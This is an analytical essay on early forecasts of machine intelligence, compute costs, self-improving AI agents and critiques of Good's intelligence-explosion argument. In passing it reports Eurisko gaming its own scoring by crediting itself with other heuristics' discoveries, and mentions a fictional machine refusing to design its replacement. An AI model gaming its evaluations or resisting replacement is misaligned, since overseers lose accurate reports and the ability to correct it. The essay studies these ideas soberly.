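Modern AI runs on accelerators, chips specialised for doing huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-digit binary numbers, and it cost about $26,000 in 2025. Newer chips do more computing per dollar. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. At that rate, 10¹⁵ operations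 a second on 16-digit binary numbers cost about $11,000. The bottom of Carlsmith's range would cost about $110 and the top about $1.1 million. These prices are for the chips alone, running at speeds that real programs rarely reach.

| Estimate | Needed to match one brain | Price of that hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ten billion artificial neurons | $100 billion |
| Moravec, 1976 | 4 × 10¹³ binary digits a second | $1 billion, falling to $1 million by 1986 |
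| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ operations a second | $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ operations a second | $1,000 by about 2030 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Probably 10¹⁵ operations a second or less | About $100,000 in 2020, $11,000 at the end of 2025 |

Good's hundred billion dollars would be about a trillion today, so the price has fallen roughly a hundred-million-fold if Carlsmith's central figure is right. The price Moravec forecast for 1986, a million dollars, was reached much later than he expected. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100, at its launch in 2022, did seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's leading chip of 2016. This suggests that 10¹⁵ operations a second cost roughly half a million dollars in 2016, so Moravec's forecast was at most about thirty years early.

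Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, explained how his predicted dates had slipped. His estimate of the computing power needed for the whole brain kept rising, and the huge state-funded project he had imagined never came. The computers available to AI researchers also stayed at about a million instructions a second until around 1990. Prices fell, but laboratories replaced million-dollar computers with equally slow workstations costing tens of thousands, so the price trend was a poor guide to the power researchers would actually have.

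Moravec's last price forecast has held up very well. At the end of 2025, 10¹⁴ operations a second cost about $1,100 in chips, four or five years ahead of his schedule. But he had offered it as a forecast of human-level robots, and cheaper chips alone didn't produce them. In 2004, Virginia Tech had a machine made of 1,100 linked Macintosh computers that did over 10¹³ operations a second and cost about six million dollars. In the 1980s Moravec had thought a whole brain needed 10¹³, which is also the bottom of Carlsmith's range. By 2020, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer was above the top of that range. Machine intelligence didn't jump on either occasion, because nobody had the software.

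Training has turned out to need far more computing than Good or Moravec allowed for, since both estimated what it would take to run a mind and left out what it would take to produce one. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. The training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷, according to New York Times figures that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: AI Loops 101*. That is nearly a thousand times as many, and it would still be nearly ten times as many if the brain were at the top of Carlsmith's range. Training OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, took about as many operations as a brain doing 10¹⁵ a second performs in five hours.

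### How their designs compare with what worked

Developers build today's leading systems in two main stages. They first train a very large neural network to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training makes behavior that scored well more likely. The early forecasters anticipated some of this surprisingly closely.

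| Forecaster | Design guess | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | A simple program that learns, taught partly by reward and punishment | Right |
| Turing | About as much teaching as a human child needs | Far too little |
| Good | A very large neural network on highly parallel hardware | Right |
| Good | Fluent language, with no need for a detailed theory of meaning | Right |
| Good | Radio links between neurons, and memory made of "subassemblies" | Nobody needed them |
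| Solomonoff | A general theory of problem solving has to come first | Working systems came without one |
| Minsky | Explicit symbols and rules, after early work on neural networks | Wrong as the main method |

Turing compared his child machine to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He defined a reward as a signal that makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur, which is still a fair description of reinforcement learning. He built a simple machine of this kind and taught it a few things, but didn't consider the experiment a real success.

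Turing also saw why rewards would not be enough. A teacher who can only reward or punish conveys at most one yes-or-no answer each time, so a pupil learning a poem this way would be punished many times. Picking one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 such answers, whereas a teacher who can use language can say the word. Training on text has the same advantage, because the network gets the correct next word at every step. Turing expected to use rewards first, to teach the machine to obey a simple language, and then do most of the teaching through that language. Modern developers start with text and add rewards later.

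Turing mentioned building in a complete system of logic as an alternative to the blank notebook, and left the choice to experiment.

Good came closest to predicting the kind of machine. He thought the network would "largely take care of" meaning if its designers chose its settings well and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. Unlike Samuel, he didn't think programmers had to understand a skill first. He also proposed pairing the network with an ordinary computer for formal operations and a large store for looking things up. Language models that run programs and search the web work in much the same way.

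Good's design resembles modern systems much less in its engineering. He imagined a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in many of the artificial neurons, with the accuracy of the tuning setting the strength of each connection. In modern systems the connections are numbers in memory. An accelerator multiplies large tables of these numbers together, using the same circuits for one part of the network after another, so no piece of hardware corresponds to a particular neuron. This is one reason a price per neuron was a poor way to estimate the cost.

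Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of the brain, of thought, or of both. He devoted about twenty pages to his subassembly theory, which he hoped would explain how people recall things. The theory modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that a memory is a group of neurons that have come to fire together. Engineers borrowed the general idea of a neural network from biology, but they built language models without an agreed theory of human memory.

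Solomonoff's case is less clear. He was right to make prediction from examples the centre of his work, since that is how language models learn. But he expected a general theory of problem solving to come before the machines, whereas researchers found what worked largely by experiment. Developers can follow the modern training recipe to produce a problem solver while learning rather little about how it solves problems, so the recipe is only arguably the theory he was waiting for.

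Minsky built a small neural-network machine in 1951 but later moved away from neural networks, the approach that eventually won. In 1969 he and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved strict limits on what the simplest networks can compute. The proofs were correct, but they didn't cover networks with many layers of adjustable connections, which developers use now. Minsky's preference for symbolic methods was reasonable at the time, because nobody had a good way to train such networks or a computer fast enough to try it on a large scale.

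### Did progress wait for hardware or for ideas?

Some of the history fits Moravec's argument well. Dettmers (2015) observes that neural-network researchers had solid ideas in the 1990s but computers too slow to use them, and that progress was rapid once they switched to graphics chips. Moravec recalled that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, when the computers available for the work finally became much faster.

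Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated statistically how far each model's training compute (the total arithmetic in its training), release date and developer explained its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The best model's training compute rose about 5,000-fold over the period (about twelve doublings), while methods that spread across the field made training only 7.5 times more efficient (about three doublings).

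The 5,000-fold increase looks too high. It compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has never published. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10²³ operations by the formula that Mertens and colleagues use, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷. That is eight times the 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its data, and about four times the figure for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-4.5 took no more than Grok 4, the increase was at most about 600-fold, or nine doublings. Compute would still be ahead by about three to one.

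Other researchers credit ideas with a larger share of the progress. In an earlier study, Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms contributed about half as much progress as growing compute. It also estimated that the transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models now use, by itself equaled almost two years of algorithmic progress.

The answer also depends on whether the question is how developers reach a new level of ability or how little compute they need to match an old one. Among the major developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute needed for one modest score fell 50-fold in about two years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level falls between 16-fold and 60-fold each year. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed tenfold, with a range from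 twofold to fiftyfold, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

Much of this saving may come from better data. Ho suspects that developers have gained more by filtering their training text, and by having models write some of it, than by inventing algorithms. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability using 3 per cent of the training compute. Moravec's argument left out data, but even with a modern accelerator, a laboratory in 1976 would have had no internet to collect text from.

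The GPT-4.5 release in February 2025 showed that a bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI found the model worse at programming than a smaller one from Anthropic. By August, OpenAI had trained a better model, GPT-5, with less compute. Epoch AI attributes this to extra work on the later stage of training, including reinforcement learning, on a smaller network. The models that Mertens and colleagues compared all came out before this, so their figures may understate the value of such methods. Demand for hardware continued despite the saving, as the size of the GPT-6 Astra run shows.

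It may not be possible to divide the credit cleanly between hardware and algorithms, because some algorithmic ideas make a large difference only on powerful hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other published work that further innovations added less than another tenfold, for a total of less than a hundredfold. Much of the rest came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. With 10¹⁵ training operations, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, and with 3 × 10¹⁶ it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of over 20,000, although 10²³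 is about a million times the number of operations used in the largest experiments with the older design.

This finding helps settle the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. McCarthy was right that the field lacked essential ideas in 1976, and Moravec was wrong to think that brute-force methods were ready to use. But a PDP-10 running continuously for a year would have carried out about 3 × 10¹³ instructions, roughly a thirtieth of the number needed to reach even the sixfold advantage. Even if someone at Stanford had thought of the transformer, they could not have found out how good it was. More computing power was needed both to test the ideas and to use them, so progress was limited mainly by hardware, although better hardware was never enough by itself.

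## Arguments from a critical threshold

Turing, Minsky and the mathematician John von Neumann each suggested some version of a threshold of ability below which self-improvement dies out and above which it sustains itself. If such a threshold exists, a machine only slightly better than its predecessors could start a long run of improvements. Researchers can now test the idea on programs that rewrite their own code.

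### Neutrons, automata and programs

In his 1950 paper, Turing took his version of the argument from nuclear physics. When a neutron enters an atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor), it may split an atom and release more neutrons, which may split further atoms. This chain reaction dies away in a small pile, because too many neutrons escape, but keeps growing in a large enough one. Turing compared the neutron to an idea entering a mind. He thought most human minds were "subcritical", meaning that an idea produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a small proportion of people one idea may lead to a whole theory. Animals' minds seemed to him very definitely subcritical.

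He then asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?", and left the question open. He was discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do, and was asking whether a machine could have ideas of its own. The passage doesn't mention machines that redesign themselves. He also admitted that his argument wasn't convincing, and counted it among his "recitations tending to produce belief".

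Turing's human example counts against a runaway. If some people are already supercritical, a single idea should keep them producing new ones at an ever faster rate for the rest of their lives. But in Turing's account they produce a theory, and at some point they finish it. The reaction must slow down, perhaps because any one idea has only so many consequences worth finding.

Von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, had reached a similar idea through different reasoning in lectures in December 1949, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and instructions for assembling it, so each generation should be simpler than the last. But today's plants and animals descend from far simpler organisms.

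To resolve this, he imagined a machine floating among loose parts. One unit reads a description on a tape and builds whatever it describes, another unit copies tapes, and a controller runs the two in turn. If the tape describes the whole machine, the machine builds a duplicate of itself and gives it a copy of the tape. Adding a device to the description produces offspring with that device, and accidental changes to the tape can pass to later generations, much as mutations do.

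Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size, which he guessed at millions of parts, can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine building others more capable than itself. He warned that the idea would remain vague until someone defined complexity properly. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* (2008) proved that a threshold of this kind exists in a formal model, where offspring are in most cases less able to reproduce than their parents.

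His argument is sound, but it concerns construction, which doesn't require intelligence, and it doesn't establish how fast development proceeds above the threshold. Bacteria were above his threshold more than three billion years ago, but animals appeared only within the last billion.

Of the three, only Minsky predicted that crossing the threshold would have rapid effects. In the 1966 passage that Scientific American reprinted, he said a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and could recognise an improvement when it found one. He thought the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough", because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He gave no reason why the evolutionary process he expected from smarter programs would be rapid, and a program could meet both conditions and still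 run out of improvements after the first few.

### What the threshold depends on

Suppose each improvement leads to k further improvements on average. One improvement then leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| k | Improvements after ten rounds | Improvements in the end |
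|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | No limit |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | No limit |

Near the threshold, a small change in k has a large effect on the final total. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.51 adds almost nothing, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total from 50 to 100. This sensitivity makes the argument appealing because it explains how a slightly better machine could have much larger effects.

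However, someone watching the process might not notice it cross the threshold. After ten rounds, a k of 0.99 and a k of 1.01 have produced almost the same number of improvements. At 1.01, each round is only 1 per cent larger than the one before, so it takes about 70 rounds for their size to double. A threshold can therefore be real without causing a discontinuity when a machine crosses it. The speed of growth after that depends on how far k is above 1 and how long each round takes. In a nuclear pile above the threshold, a round can take a fraction of a second, whereas in recent experiments with self-improving programs it takes hours.

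Luck matters too, because k is only an average. Suppose k is 1.1 and the number of follow-up improvements varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution. A chain that starts from one improvement will still die out about 82 per cent of the time. If researchers start ten separate chains, the chance that all of them die out is about 14 per cent. So one stalled program is weak evidence that k is below 1.

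The formula also assumes that k stays constant. This is reasonable for a pile, because the thousandth uranium atom to split releases about as many neutrons as the first. But improvements to a program differ in difficulty, and whoever is looking for them tends to find the easy ones first. Suppose k starts at 1.5, well above the threshold, and falls by 10% in each later round. The rounds grow until the fourth and then shrink, and the process ends after about 20 improvements. If k had stayed at 1.5, there would have been 171 improvements after ten rounds, and the rounds would still be growing.

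The improvements can also shrink. If each one leads to exactly one more, worth 10 per cent less, the process never stops, but the total gain approaches only ten times the value of the first.

But k could also rise, because a better program may find improvements that its predecessor missed. Good's argument about machines designing better machines relies on this. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is stronger, so somebody has to build such programs and measure what happens.

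### Programs built to improve themselves

Early attempts at self-improving programs made almost no progress. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, which dates from the late 1950s, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. According to Solomonoff, Newell and Simon tried to get the program to improve its own methods and failed.

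Douglas Lenat got further at Stanford with AM, a program that used a large body of heuristics to explore mathematics but eventually stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to its inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as well. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* described AM's successor, which could create and modify its own heuristics. Eurisko helped him win a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that human players had not thought of. Lenat took about 60 per cent of the credit himself because he had steered the search.

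Eurisko's self-improvement failed on Minsky's second condition, recognising an improvement. The program rated heuristics by what they had helped to discover. One new heuristic rose almost to the top rating only by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of things that other heuristics had found. Solomonoff reported in 1985 that Lenat had still not got Eurisko to devise good heuristics for itself, though he remained optimistic.

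AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, relies on people to meet this condition. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies the instructions, a starting program and an automatic scorer. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the best-scoring versions go back into a pool for further changes. The system looked for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) of 54 sizes. It matched the best known method for 38 and beat it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The most famous result cut the number of multiplications for one size from 49 to 48.

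In that work AlphaEvolve changed other programs but not itself. Google DeepMind also used it to speed up a routine for training Gemini, the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on. The routine became 23 per cent faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. This is a feedback loop, but an indirect and very weak one, and engineers had to choose the routine and deploy the change.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) presents a system much closer to what Minsky described. The system is named after a theoretical design that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful, but it uses tests instead of proof. It is an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. The agent edits its own harness, the code that controls how the model uses tools, keeps notes and checks its work. The language model stays the same. Each new version attempts some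 programming problems. Every version that can still edit code joins an archive, and any archived version can become the parent of later ones.

After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50 per cent of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in published software, up from 20 per cent. On a second test, Polyglot, its score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the exercises used to guide the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set, so about a third of the apparent gain didn't carry over. The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent began to view files a few lines at a time, replace short passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best.

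When the original agent made all the changes in a control experiment, progress tapered off quickly. This suggests that the later versions were better at improving agents. But each run took about two weeks, and a harness can only make better use of the model it has. The same evolved harness raised the score of the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but that of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23 to 33 per cent.

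Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed a limit of that design by letting the agent also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change. They developed the procedure on two tasks, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for simulated robots. They then applied it to an unrelated task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds it produced an agent that scored 0.63, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored zero.

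That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the untrained agent scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 rounds and let the procedure keep changing, the system with earlier experience reached 0.64 and one that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience saved time but didn't clearly raise the score at which progress levelled off. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

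Among the successors, ELITE, from November 2026, has one of the highest scores. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, reports that ELITE raised its result on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, from 60 to 85.6 per cent without changing the underlying model. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the comparison used 60 problems, so the gain amounts to about 15 more problems solved. AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, is more informative about the threshold, because its developers tested whether the improved agent was also better at making improvements.

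Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent propose rewrites of another agent that did AI research tasks on a fixed budget. The system kept a rewrite only if it did better on hidden tests. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's engineers had reached 0.749 after two years of improving the agent by hand. The new agent switched between several search strategies instead of always refining its best solution, and its prompts were up to 50 times shorter. On four outside benchmarks it matched or beat the engineers' version.

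That is an impressive result, but the agent proposing the rewrites was the engineers' own version, so the eight-day result depended on their two years of work. Two of the seven successes came within the first six proposals, and the other five took 79 more. This fits the idea that easy improvements are found first, but seven successes are too few to establish a trend.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test. They had an improved agent from the middle of the run propose rewrites, and compared it with the engineers' version in the same role. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' version. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive. More runs would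 have been too expensive.

Few others have tried such a test. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of systems that their developers describe as recursively self-improving. Only 26 claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved, and only four of those compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. Most of the rest can show that the final program is better, but that would also be true if k were 0.5. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, similarly found that systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has established reliable acceleration.

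Some of the gains may also come from the many attempts a self-improving program makes at its test problems. A fixed program might do as well with the same budget for extra attempts. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison with equal budgets in which automatic changes to the harness did not consistently beat simply making more attempts.

The best evidence for a threshold comes from running the same self-improvement loop on models of different ability. *Dalek* describes STOP, a program that improves other programs and is then given its own code to improve. Its average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the underlying model but fell with weaker models. Huxiu reports a similar pattern for a method in which a model edits its own parameters. A 27-billion-parameter model kept improving for eight rounds and gained 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but small models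 gained nothing or got worse.

This matches von Neumann's argument, with decline below a certain level and improvement above it. A gain of 6.6 points is still far too small to count as an explosion.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If models acquire abilities abruptly as they grow, one of them might become a capable self-improver with little warning. Jason Wei and colleagues argued that such abrupt change occurs in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems when trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations, and scores rose sharply above that level.

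Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring had created the jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was smooth.

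The effect is easy to reproduce on paper. Suppose a problem has a 20-digit answer, each tenfold increase in training compute halves the chance of getting any given digit wrong, and mistakes in different digits are independent.

| Training compute | Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | Practically 0% |
| 10 | 68% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 84% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 44% |
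| 100,000 | 98% | 67% |

The middle column follows a simple rule throughout. But on a 100-problem test that gives credit only for fully correct answers, the two smallest models would almost certainly both score zero, and a forecaster who looked only at those scores would have no sign that scores would rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many of the jumps were predictable in principle. Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, but doubted that it explained every case. The jumps can still matter, because sometimes only a complete answer is useful. A program with one misplaced bracket may not run, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discards any version of itself that can no longer edit code. In such cases, a smooth rise in skill produces a steep rise in what the system can do.

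Later work suggests that scoring methods do not fully explain some of the jumps. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text. On certain tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a particular value, then improved. This held even with scoring rules that give partial credit. Models of different sizes began to improve at about the same prediction error, so the threshold depended on how well a model had learned rather than on its size.

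These thresholds lie far apart. In the examples Wei and colleagues collected, models needed over a hundred times as much training to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences as they needed for the arithmetic. With thresholds this spread out, overall performance can climb fairly steadily even if each ability arrives abruptly. If 100 abilities switched on at points spread evenly over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, each tenfold step would add about 20 of them.

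Thresholds for particular tasks are real, but nobody has observed a single threshold at which intelligence as a whole starts to grow rapidly. Self-improvement could still be a special case, because it is the one ability that might speed up the development of all the others. Some programs can now improve themselves to a limited degree, but researchers have not shown that k stays above 1 in any of them.

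## Good's argument that machines would design better machines

Good expected self-improvement to keep going once it started because a machine that surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a better one. The argument takes up two sentences of Good's 1965 paper, and later writers on both sides of the question still begin by quoting them.

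### The argument step by step

With the steps he left out added, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
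6. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good's argument opens with a definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which can't be false, although nobody may ever build such a machine. His next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. This is surely true at least in part, though designers also have to build and test things. Together, these premises imply that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at the intellectual part of design.

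It doesn't yet follow that the machine could improve on itself. Good wrote that it could design "even better machines" but didn't say better than what. A designer better than any person can make better machines than any person could, but those machines might still be worse than the designer. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers adds the assumption that people designed the first such machine. Since human designers were able to make that machine, a better designer should be able to make a better one. The same reasoning then applies to each successor. This works as long as better machines are possible and greater design skill always leads to them.

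A machine that could design a better one might not do so. Good mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. His answer addresses the machine's fear of being replaced, but not the possibility that its owners run out of money or decide to stop. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is that people or machines will choose not to continue.

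### Better machines without an explosion

Even if every machine designs a better one, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the gains may shrink. For example, instead of every redesign adding 50 per cent to the machine's ability, the first might add 50 per cent, the next 25 per cent, the next 12.5 per cent, and so on.

| Redesigns | Ability if every gain is 50% | Ability if the gains halve each time |
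|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 58 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 2.4 |

Good's premises can establish only that each machine is better than its designer, which is true in both columns. Yet one column reaches 58 after ten rounds, and the other never gets past 2.4. The main gap in the argument is that the premises don't determine which case would occur, and Good obscures this by writing "unquestionably". The two cases are also identical after the first redesign and still fairly close after the second, so an observer could learn very little from early success about which one was under way.

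Shrinking gains lead to a ceiling only if they shrink quickly enough. If the gain in each round is 50 per cent divided by the number of the round (50, 25, 16.7, 12.5 and so on), ability has no upper limit, but it takes about 2,600 redesigns to reach 58.

The time each redesign takes matters as much as its gain. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and argues that most models of the feedback loop neglect it. With a constant gain of 50 per cent, ten redesigns take ten years if each one takes a year, and ten weeks if each takes a week. But better machines may take longer to design. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes 50 per cent longer than the last, the tenth is finished after 113 years. Ability then rises in a straight line, by half the first machine's ability every year, even though each redesign adds 50 per cent.

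The first nuclear chain reaction shows how large this effect can be. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran an atomic pile for 28 minutes, with each neutron leading on average to 1.0006 more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains that the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the undelayed neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

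The loops by which AI could improve AI also run at very different speeds. In Ord's examples, replacing the technology that prints today's most advanced chips takes decades, improving training methods takes months, and rewriting the code around a model takes seconds. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, because each changes only a small part of the system. This fits the experiments in which programs rewrote their own harnesses and then levelled off. He also doubts that the time a loop takes can shrink towards zero for any of them. If it can't, and each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth eventually settles at a steady percentage a year.

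A process that levels off can still cause a discontinuity. If the earlier trend was growth of 50 per cent a year, a 2.4-fold gain is a little over two years of progress. Nobody would notice anything unusual if that gain were spread over two years, but if all the redesigns took place in one week, progress would jump ahead by two years.

### One clever person or a whole community

Good defined his machine by comparison with any one person. But large groups of people design machines, using expensive equipment and the results of many experiments. Suppose a company with 2,000 equally good engineers buys a machine that does the work of 20 of them. The machine far surpasses any one of the engineers, but it increases the company's design effort by only 1 per cent.

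Good's strong definition partly protects his argument. The machine has to surpass the physicist at physics and the programmer at programming, so it combines skills that a company would otherwise have to spread over many people. The word "far" also has no upper limit, and a machine that surpassed individuals by enough would outdo the whole community too. But people would have to build that machine first, without help from an intelligence explosion. Setting the required ability higher therefore makes the argument safer but less informative about the weaker machines that will come earlier.

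If a machine were only as capable as its human designers, most of Good's argument would fail, because there would be no reason to think it could design something they couldn't. Good came close to this problem when he discussed B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make people in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent, though he gave no reason for the figure.

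Chalmers uses a separate premise for the step from human-level AI to something better. He argues that people will probably create human-level AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning, and that improving the method will soon produce a more capable system. That is plausible, since developers usually keep improving software after the first version works. But the premise relies on ordinary progress by human engineers, and by "soon" Chalmers means within decades, so it doesn't support a sudden jump.

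Copying is a better answer to the problem of numbers. A hundred copies of the machine in the example would match all 2,000 engineers. At Good's price of a hundred billion dollars per brain, this would have been absurdly expensive, but a copy of a modern program costs only the hardware to run it. It is less clear how much the copies would achieve together. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, allows that a larger society of machines would invent things faster and might count as a single "super-organism". He adds that an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but that nobody knows whether larger colonies are more intelligent still, and that larger groups of people don't clearly make better decisions.

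Copies don't remove the need for experiments either. Suppose a redesign takes ten months of thought and two months of testing. If machines do the thinking a hundred times as fast, the whole job takes 2.1 months instead of twelve, so it goes less than six times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time at all, the job would still take two months.

### Do the gains keep pace?

Chalmers set out to make Good's argument rigorous enough that a critic would have to say which premise is wrong. He argues that, unless something intervenes, there will be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The crucial premise, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

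Chalmers notes that the thesis could fail if each gain in intelligence led to a smaller one. A 10 per cent gain might lead to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the whole endless series would raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. If the gains stayed at 10 per cent, a machine would be a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations, so Chalmers says the thesis needs to hold for only a limited number of steps.

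Good offers little evidence for the thesis. He says that 10 per cent more ability would probably lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent, and gives Alan Turing as an example. He thought Turing's design ability was only relatively slightly greater than an average person's, but enough that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) makes two good objections to this example. He first points out that it comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations. He also notes that Chalmers infers design ability from intelligence. Plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

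Chalmers can avoid the confusion between intelligence and design ability because he also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only some ability, perhaps programming, that helps machines create successors with more of the same ability. But an explosion in programming ability might not bring similar gains in other abilities. He has no comparable answer to the objection that one early example can't support a long series of gains.

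The AI researcher Drew McDermott also objected that a series of ever-smaller increases can reach a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his definitions rule out such a series because they require every new machine to improve on the last by at least a fixed minimum. His reply is logically correct, but McDermott's series is still a reason to question whether machines can keep producing successors that meet that minimum.

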